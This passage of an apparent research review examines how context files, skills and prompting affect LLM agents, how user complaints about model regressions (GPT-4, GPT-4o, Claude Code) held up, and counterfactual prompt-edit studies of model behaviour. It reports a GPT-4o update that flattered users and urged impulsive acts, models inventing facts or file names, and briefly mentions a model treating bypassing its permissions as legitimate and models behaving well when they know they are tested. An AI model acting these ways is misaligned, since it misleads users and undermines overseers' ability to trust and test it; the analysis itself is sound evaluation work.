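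| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Averaged over the four agents, model-written files added 20% to the cost on the standard tasks and 23% on the new ones.

The agents responded to the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, versus fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning tokens with a model-written file. So written advice can make an agent put in more effort, but here that didn't produce more working solutions.

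Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews seem to be useless, since they didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. Agents can find out how a project is organised by exploring it, so an overview mostly contains information they would have learned anyway.

The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from files that developers write. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −1 to +6 points. Passing tests is also a narrow definition of success. A developer who writes "never edit the generated files" may care more about whether the agent obeys than about its success rate. The evidence on cost is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study of AGENTS.md files that reported improvements in efficiency with OpenAI's Codex agents.

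### Skills

The results are much better for skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of job, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. An agent opens a skill when it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills from public and partner sources. The median instruction file is short, at about 1,200 tokens.

The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity. Most would take a human specialist between one and four hours, and 28 would take longer. The experiment tested 18 combinations of model and harness (the software around the model), with and without skills chosen by experts. Each combination had three trials per task. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness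 went from 46.8% to 66.5%.

These figures probably overstate what a typical skill would do, because the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The experiment also had no control in which agents received the same amount of irrelevant text, though it's hard to see how irrelevant text could have raised one task's pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%.

The gains suggest that written advice is most useful when it is brief and gives a model specific information it lacks. The pass rate rose by 28.8 points in natural science and by 11.6 in software engineering, where models already have a lot of knowledge. The most helpful skills contained things like working scripts with sensible defaults, the quirks of a data source, or the exact file format a task required. Compact skills added 19.0 points, while exhaustive documentation added 0.7.

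Three of the agents scored 8 to 12 points lower when they wrote skills for themselves than when they had none. This was partly because they confidently wrote down wrong procedures. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task, and sometimes an agent never opened the skill it had written.

Skills containing expert advice lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, though never by more than 7.4 points. On some of these tasks, the skill prescribed an elaborate method when the agent would otherwise have used a simpler one that worked.

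### Which advice holds up

The advice with the best support is to say exactly what you want. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can learn to do this by randomly assigning 30 novices to two kinds of training. One group learned requirement-oriented prompt engineering (ROPE) by practising describing what a Tetris game and an email proofreader should do, while a tutoring program pointed out anything they had missed or got wrong. The control group watched a 20-minute video of standard prompting advice and then practised the same two tasks with ChatGPT.

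Before and after the training, both groups wrote prompts to reproduce an existing game and an existing chatbot. The ROPE group's average score rose by 19.1 points, from 21.9% to 40.9%. The control group, which started at 24.8%, gained 0.7 points.

Half of that score measured how completely the prompt stated the requirements, which is what the ROPE group had practised. The other half measured whether GPT-4o's output had the right features, and on that half the group gained 12.7 points. These participants also spent longer on their final prompts (19 minutes, compared with 14), so extra effort may explain some of the improvement. Each group had 15 people, and the test tasks were much like the practice ones, so the experiment doesn't show how far the skill carries over to other work.

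The more detailed results make the explanation more convincing. Prompts that left out more requirements tended to produce worse output (a correlation of −0.49), while mistakes in the stated requirements had almost no relationship with quality (0.05). The model could often correct an error but couldn't infer an unusual requirement. For example, one game had to cross out the winning cells, and a popular tool that improves prompts automatically never added that requirement when a participant had left it out. The tool raised the control group's gain to 7.3 points, still well below the ROPE group's. The ROPE group's gain grew to 23 points when the researchers gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, which followed the requirements better but still depended on people to state them.

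Some evidence also supports specifying the output format. In the first Wharton report, the baseline prompt ended by telling the model to reply with "The correct answer is" followed by its answer. Results with this prompt differed significantly from those with the other three in 11 of 18 comparisons. GPT-4o got about 30% of the questions right in all 100 trials with the format instruction, and about 21% without it. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were about 30% and 17%. But the number of questions the models got right more than half the time didn't differ significantly, so the instruction seems to have made answers more consistent without helping with questions the models usually got wrong. Scoring errors might explain some of this, because software that occasionally misread free-form answers would produce the same pattern. A fixed format is still useful if another program has to read the answer.

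The case for including worked examples is weaker than their popularity suggests. Wharton recommends concrete examples over personas, but tested only personas in the fourth report. Skills may contain examples mixed with scripts and instructions, so the gains on SkillsBench don't show how much the examples contributed. Schulhoff searched at length for a prompt to detect entrapment, and the automatic method that beat him worked largely by choosing examples. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one task. The fifteen people in the ROPE control group watched a video that recommended examples, personas and output formats, practised for the rest of the session, and then wrote prompts that were hardly any better than before.

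## Impressions that a model has changed: user surveys and incident reports

Most people form an opinion of a model by trying a few tasks of their own and judging the replies by their own criteria, which is called vibe-testing. Few run a prompt 25 times first. People also rely on such impressions to tell whether a model they use every day has got worse. In two well-documented cases, their impressions were right when the developer's own tests had found little or nothing wrong, but they were much less successful at explaining what had changed.

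### What vibe-testers do

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through sites such as X and Reddit. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all respondents were technical and 92% used AI daily, so the figures don't describe chatbot users in general.

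Respondents most often tested models by trying tasks from their own work and by comparing two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work.

The 86% is easy to overinterpret. A model can feel different from its scores because the benchmark missed something or because the user drew a strong conclusion from a few replies, and the survey results can't separate these explanations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* also found that people's ratings can follow what they were told about a model more closely than what it does.

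Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they chose by vibe-testing, to extract the individual tests, then checked the results by hand. They concluded that people personalise both what they test and how they judge the answers. For example, one reviewer asked for an explanation that used cooking to reach a non-technical audience, and praised an answer for being intuitive and familiar. Another person could get the same two correct answers and prefer the other one.

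### Simulated users who change their minds

To see how much this matters, Itzhak and colleagues automated the process for programming questions. A model turns a short description of a user, such as a student with limited Python experience, into a list of preferences. A model then rewrites benchmark questions as that user might ask them, without changing the task. Two models answer the rewritten questions, and software tests their code. If only one model's code is correct, that model wins. Otherwise, AI judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work.

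The researchers invented four users and gave each a set of priorities. They also reworded the questions without adding anything personal, to check whether any change of wording would have the same effect. This is how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, on a set of short Python problems:

| Simulated user | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
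|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The original prompts were the same for all four users, so the range from 1% to 91% in that column comes from the judging. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long answers like a tutor's. The judges knew when they were judging for a beginner, but the original prompts didn't include this information. Once it was added, GPT-5.1 won most of the time. So some of the reversal may just show that a model does better when users say what they want, as in the experiment that trained novices to state their requirements.

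The reversals were weaker in other comparisons. Personalising the prompts barely affected the beginner's choice between two Qwen models of different sizes. With personalised prompts, Gemini 3 Pro went from a rough tie with a tiny open model to winning at least 90% of the time for three of the four users.

The judges are the main problem. For the comparison in the table, they were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, which included both models being compared. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the prompts, although the results were mostly similar when another model rewrote them. Across the study, the judges agreed with each other 78% of the time.

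As a check, six graduate students judged 32 of the comparisons. On the 24 that used original prompts, they agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time. That is encouraging, but the researchers had left out comparisons where fewer than two judges agreed or the answers were long. Only eight comparisons used personalised prompts. Agreement on those was low, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

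The human check therefore supports the judgments made on the original prompts but not those made on the personalised ones, and the reversal depends on both. The students were also judging on behalf of imaginary beginners. The study makes it plausible that people with different needs should choose different models, but it doesn't show that a real beginner would prefer GPT-5.1 three times out of four.

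A side-by-side comparison is also the easy case, because both answers are on the screen. Someone who thinks a model has got worse since last month is comparing today's answers with their memory of answers to different questions.

### The 2023 argument about GPT-4

Many users complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse. Peter Welinder, then a vice-president at OpenAI, denied it and suggested that people who use a model heavily start to notice problems they had missed.

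That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The June version seemed much worse. Accuracy at identifying whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, even if neither could tell whether a number was prime. In the programming test, the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which are helpful in a chat window but stopped the test from running the code.

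The researchers later added numbers that weren't prime. The June version still scored lower, at 51% compared with 84%, partly because it was less likely to reason step by step when asked.

So GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and users whose prompts suited the March version had good reason to complain. But the test results didn't show that the model was less able to write code. Complaints that a model is "getting dumber" tend to confuse a change in behaviour with a loss of ability.

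### GPT-4o felt slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

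Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, reported that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those reports alone, and it launched it.

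The testers noticed that the model seemed "slightly off" but didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Their vague impression was hard to test. Someone could easily have tested a more specific one, such as "it praises bad ideas", by giving both versions of the model 50 bad business plans and counting the compliments. OpenAI had no check for sycophancy in its launch process and added one afterwards.

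The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. A larger test would have given the same misleading result more precisely.

OpenAI's update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

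OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on testers' judgments, even when the A/B tests look good. That seems sensible after this case, but one case isn't enough to tell how much weight those judgments deserve. GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024. If testers had misgivings about every update, their misgivings about this one told OpenAI very little. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had wrongly felt that something was off.

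### Claude Code, in order

Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. In a postmortem published that September, the company attributed the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers configured for a different kind of request. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

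In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into new complaints, this time about its programming agent, Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted the most detailed one on GitHub on 2 April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports her claim that Claude had been getting worse at complex engineering since February. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026) quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

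Most people with this complaint could offer only examples, but Laurenzo included an analysis of 6,852 session files. The developer Ben Vanik supplied the logs, and Claude wrote up the results. Vanik's copy is online as benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

In the analysis, the number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 between 30 January and 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6% of all edits to 34%. The user also interrupted Claude more than six times as often per tool call. These measures are sensible because an agent that changes code without reading it first is likely to break something.

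The analysis linked the decline to Claude's hidden reasoning. Between 5 and 12 March, Anthropic gradually stopped showing the text of this reasoning, which also removed it from the logs. The analysis says that the change "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality. It also estimated, from another field in the logs, that the amount of reasoning had already fallen by about two-thirds in late February. On Hacker News, a commenter who claimed to have written the analysis accused Anthropic of hiding the text so that nobody would notice.

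Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. Hiding the text changed only the display, Cherny wrote, and had no effect on how much Claude reasoned. But two other changes could have reduced it:

- On 9 February, Claude Opus 4.6 arrived with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn.
- On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium.

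Cherny told users who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting. One user then sent in five transcripts, and Cherny later confirmed that those sessions had already been on high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as the version number of a payment service, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. One person replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and got similarly poor results.

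On 23 April, Anthropic published its findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages | 16 April | 20 April |

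Anthropic expected the first change to make Claude slightly less capable and much faster, and now says this was the wrong trade-off. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. The third was an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

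### Why Anthropic's tests missed it

Anthropic tested all three changes, but not under the conditions its users faced. Many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of Anthropic's test sessions. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

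The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it ran a wider range of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how precise this one was, and a single result picked from many could be due to chance. The drop was still a good reason to remove the length limit, since shorter messages weren't worth the risk.

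No individual user could have detected a drop that small by counting successes, because telling a 60% success rate from a 57% one takes about 4,200 independent tasks per version. Opus 4.7 also came out on the same day as the instruction, so anyone who thought Claude Code had changed that week would have been right even without the instruction.

### What the dates say about the causes

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The descriptions do match. An agent that reasons less, or forgets its reasoning, might well edit files it hasn't read. But the analysis also gives weekly figures, and the dates don't match nearly as well:

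| Week beginning | Files read per edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Effort lowered; Anthropic starts hiding the reasoning |
| 9 March | 2.2 | All reasoning hidden |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Deletion bug begins |
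| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

About four-fifths of the ratio's fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had happened by the week of 16 February, before Anthropic made any of the three changes or started hiding the reasoning. The lower effort setting may explain some of the smaller decline in March. The logs overlap with the deletion bug for only a week, and they end two weeks before Anthropic introduced the length limit.

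Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, and it is one of the two changes Cherny named. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention it. The company may have ruled it out, or may have thought it was working as intended. The dates alone can't show whether adaptive thinking was the cause, because Opus 4.6 arrived at the same time. A new model might read fewer files for reasons unrelated to how long it reasons.

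The user's work was also changing. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. By early March, Vanik was running at least five to ten, spread over ten projects. Different projects need different amounts of reading, which could affect the ratio even if the model stayed the same. The baseline is also small. The published percentages imply about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 for 8 to 23 March. Claude had deleted most of Vanik's January logs.

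### Right about the change, wrong about the reason

Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic confirmed this for March and April. The logs are good evidence that Claude was reading less before it edited, at least on these projects. The claim that it was also reasoning less has some support, since Cherny named two changes that could have caused this.

The analysis's claim about hidden text is inconsistent with its own figures. It estimates that the median length of Claude's reasoning was about 2,200 characters in early February, 560 in the first five days of March and 600 after Anthropic had hidden all of it. If these estimates are right, the reasoning stopped getting shorter at about the time Anthropic hid the text. The supposedly precise correlation is based on one complaint, dated 8 March, the day the hidden share passed half. People may also have become more suspicious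 of bad answers once they could no longer see the reasoning.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Vanik wrote a script that looked for phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced Claude to keep working. It triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik added each phrase after Claude had used it in a bad session, and the script seems not to have existed in the good period. Running it on the older transcripts would have been a fair test.

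The analysis also reports that requests to Claude rose 80-fold from February to March while the number of user prompts hardly changed. It attributes part of the rise to Claude's repeated mistakes. But it counts only 1,498 requests for all of February, and its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February alone. One request can produce several tool calls, but an average above ten seems unlikely. The February count is probably incomplete, which would make the 80-fold figure meaningless.

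*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's blog post, is unusual because it checks earlier explanations against Anthropic's postmortem. It concludes that "specific causal stories were overfit to accurate behavioral data". That is a fair description of Laurenzo's case, but the post may have been wrong to drop one reasonable explanation. It had blamed some users' faster-draining usage limits on a deliberate change to how long Claude Code stores recent text for reuse, then blamed the deletion bug instead because Anthropic's postmortem did. But the storage change showed up in users' logs on 6 March, almost three weeks before the bug. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026), an Anthropic employee had also confirmed that the change was real and intentional. Both the change and the bug could have drained users' limits.

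### Complaints about products that hadn't changed

Anthropic says the three changes did not affect its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. But in the discussion under bcherny's reply, one person reported the same decline when using Opus 4.6 through Copilot. Another, who had used Claude models in a different programming agent since December, said the models had become unusable there too in the past month.

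If Anthropic is right, these people reported a decline that its three changes couldn't have caused. They may have read about other users' problems and started looking for them, or they may have been right, in which case the postmortem is incomplete. Running the same tasks through the API in February and April would have been an easy way to find out, but nobody seems to have kept the results.

Public measurements did little to settle whether the model had changed. On 12 April, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The first score was based on six tasks and the second on 30. VentureBeat reports that on the six shared tasks, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of the difference seemed to come from a single answer.

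Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites figures from the security company Veracode as a sign that code quality had suffered. In Veracode's tests, Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. The scores of these three different models are practically the same. They show that Claude often writes insecure code, but not that it had started to do so more often.

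### The complaints that never get a postmortem

Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 postmortems and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o can make users' impressions look more reliable than they are, because companies write postmortems when they find a fault. In all three cases, users sensed a problem that the company's tests had missed. When users complain and the company finds nothing, it usually issues a short denial.

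The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber* describes complaints that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse. Anthropic replied that it had found no widespread problems and had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it. It had also denied similar claims in April 2024. Some users later said the model was back to normal.

A denial isn't strong evidence, so we can't count those complaints as false alarms. Nolan writes that in 2026 Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and only after that admitted to mistakes. If Laurenzo and others had given up after the first reply, their complaint might have looked like another groundless one.

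We don't know how often a wave of complaints is justified. Suppose a model gets worse in one month out of ten, and complaints spread in 90% of those months and in 30% of the months when nothing has changed. Over 100 months, nine waves of complaints would be justified and 27 would not, so only a quarter would be right. If complaints spread in just 5% of the unchanged months, two-thirds would be right. A collection of postmortems would look the same in both cases, since it would contain only the nine justified waves.

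Some reports that a model has got worse are probably false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raises the possibility of habituation, in which people get used to what once seemed magical and start to notice the flaws. Welinder gave much the same explanation in 2023. People also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, so it can fail more often without getting worse. With millions of users, some will get a run of bad answers by chance every week, then find each other online.

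Habituation is also a problematic explanation because it can be used to dismiss any complaint. If it is right, people will grow dissatisfied even when the model stays the same, so a test should keep the model unchanged. A company could tell some users that it had updated a model when it hadn't, and see how many reported a decline. None of the three incidents included such a test.

An individual can run a simpler test. The person who splits restaurant bills could save 50 of them with the correct answers and run the set every month with the same prompt and settings, whether or not the chatbot seems worse. Fifty bills would reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a drop of a few percentage points. If accuracy holds steady in a month when the chatbot seems to have got worse, the problem probably lies in the newer tasks or in the user's expectations. Writing down each suspicion before looking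 at the results would give a rough hit rate for that person's impressions after a year or two. No one has published even a rough hit rate for the complaints about GPT-4 or Claude.

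## Editing prompts to find what causes a behaviour

The arguments about Claude Code were hard to settle partly because the model, its settings and the user's work all changed within a few weeks, and nobody could go back and vary them one at a time. If the original model is still available, you can change one thing in the prompt that produced the odd behaviour and run the prompt again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which has investigated thousands of behaviours that nobody planted.

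### The four steps of CHIVE

1. Sample. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, and most of the rest involve tools or a system prompt.
2. Screen. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of responses. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
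3. Investigate. Opus tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model under study answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a third model applies the fixed question to every response.
4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, from 1 to 10. For evaluation data, the researchers keep explanations that score at least 8.

Fixing the question in advance stops the investigator from redefining the behaviour to suit a favourite theory. Screening took the most manual work, because using a written rubric alone kept producing dull behaviours. The researchers repeatedly reviewed the selections and added examples of what they wanted, so which behaviours counted as "unexpected" depended partly on their taste.

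Some causes would be hard to guess. One model invented a file name because its system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it always pointed out that the file was missing. Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

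### Why Gemma misread a function

In one investigation, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script, randomNum(max, min), picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than max, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. In 26 of 30 responses, it treated "max" as the upper limit.

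The names are an obvious suspect. But the long script might also have distracted Gemma, or it might have noticed a bug and politely said nothing. The investigator tested all three ideas:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (max, min) | 26 |
| Parameters renamed a, b | 1 |
| Renamed a, min | 5 |
| Renamed max, offset | 2 |
| Renamed multiplier, offset | 3 |
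| Renamed range, offset | 6 |
| Renamed upper, lower | 17 |
| Rest of the script removed | 28 |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 22 |
| Gemma asked to find bugs | 13 |

The names clearly matter, and the surrounding script doesn't. The error is common only when both "max" and "min" are present, so a single edit can mislead. Someone who replaced only one of them would have blamed that word alone.

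Other parts of the written explanation are less well supported. One is that the more strongly the names suggest limits, the more errors Gemma makes. The difference between 17 errors and 6 supports this, but the differences between 6, 3 and 1 could be due to chance. Another is that the names create an expectation strong enough to override Gemma's reasoning. This is a claim about mechanism, which none of these edits can establish.

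The effect of the request to find bugs is the hardest result to interpret. The request halved the errors, but the investigator listed this as evidence *against* the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, because many errors remained. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from responses that discussed other bugs and never gave a range, since these count as free of the error under the fixed question.

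### Which results count as ground truth

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they use the measured outcomes as ground truth instead. Those outcomes don't depend on whether an explanation is right.

The researchers take up to two true claims and two false ones from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. With 30 responses to each prompt, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 13 points, so a single cut-off at 30 would mislabel many borderline cases.

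A claim can therefore count as false even when the edit has a real effect of ten points. The bug-finding edit changed the rate by 43 points, which falls in the gap, so it counts as neither. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth testing.

Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions. The first drops claims whose cause a judge rates as too vague. The second has another agent repeat the edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and drops the claim if the result doesn't recur. The third drops claims whose edit changed more than one thing. The first filter removes between a third and two-thirds of claims, and the other two remove about 10% each.

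Many of the behaviours that the first filter removes seem arbitrary. For example, a small edit to a prompt might change a protagonist's name from Sarah to Anna. The researchers think such effects may eventually have explanations, but they don't expect anyone to predict them from properties of the model that people can currently describe.

This is discouraging for practitioners, because even after a capable agent had run a series of experiments, the best available cause was often vague. More capable models also produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. The researchers selected for clear causes and balanced the true and false claims, so the filtered claims can't be used to estimate how often odd behaviour has a clear cause or how often a plausible guess is right.

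The method is cheap. An investigation for the evaluation data cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, including $0.96 for the edits and $0.75 for verification. A lighter version, with ten responses per prompt, cost about $0.90. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study. A developer who has already found a puzzling behaviour could skip the screening and test a dozen explanations for about a dollar.

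### Can a reader predict what an edit will do?

Practitioners usually judge a cause by reading the conversation, without running edits. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well AI agents do this. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. On the Gemma claims it reached an AUC of 0.814, and correctly judged 73% of the edits that mattered and 74% of those that didn't. So a good reader's intuition is much better than guessing but still wrong about a quarter of the time, though the test didn't include human readers.

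Other agents could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. None of the tools helped any of the three predictors:

| AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
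| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The researchers tried several ways to overturn this result, but none produced a gain. They repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, and on the full set of unfiltered Gemma claims. They varied the number of tool calls and how much of the transcript each call covered. They also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

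The tools changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's yes-or-no answers, so the agents weren't simply ignoring them. Most of these changes were towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that affected the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

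In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. An agent that read only the transcript noticed this and leaned towards the correct answer, that changing the default would matter. An agent that saw the autoencoder's descriptions, which repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, wrongly concluded that it wouldn't.

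The test covers only causes that someone can check by editing a prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why the result may not carry over to other uses. First, most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations. Second, developers also use these tools to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. But the researchers point out that such a claim is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions without that belief, which is also a prediction about the effect of an edit.

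Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, appears to have commented under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that this is a fair test but not the strongest case for the tools. Marks is more hopeful about questions that prompt edits can't easily answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it knew it was in a test. Researchers can't just make the test more realistic and compare the results, because it is hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. That is a good reason not to dismiss the tools, but this experiment provides no evidence that they work in such cases.

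### Training models on their own experiments

The same claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a prompt edit would change their own behaviour. Opus had investigated the smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, had investigated itself, so its training didn't depend on a stronger model.

They then tested the models on a kind of question that wasn't in the training data. Each prompt contained a hint, such as the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The model had followed the hint, and had to say whether removing it would change its answer. In half the cases, it would have given the same answer without the hint.

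| Model and hint | Said yes when the hint mattered, before and after training | Said yes when it didn't, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100%, 82% | 100%, 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 99%, 83% | 99%, 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0%, 11% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 19%, 45% | 1%, 1% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always answered yes and the larger one almost always no. Training helped both, though the larger model still missed most of the hints that had influenced it. On new CHIVE claims, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript.

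The models might have learned general patterns in their behaviour that an outsider could learn just as well, rather than learning to look inside themselves. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model being described did. So the test found no privileged access, meaning information about a model's own workings that only that model can use. An earlier experiment with the same two models did find some in a narrower task, and the researchers aren't sure why the results differ.

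Training models to write full explanations worked less well. On the hint questions, the larger model's accuracy at identifying whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently included specific edits that were often wrong.

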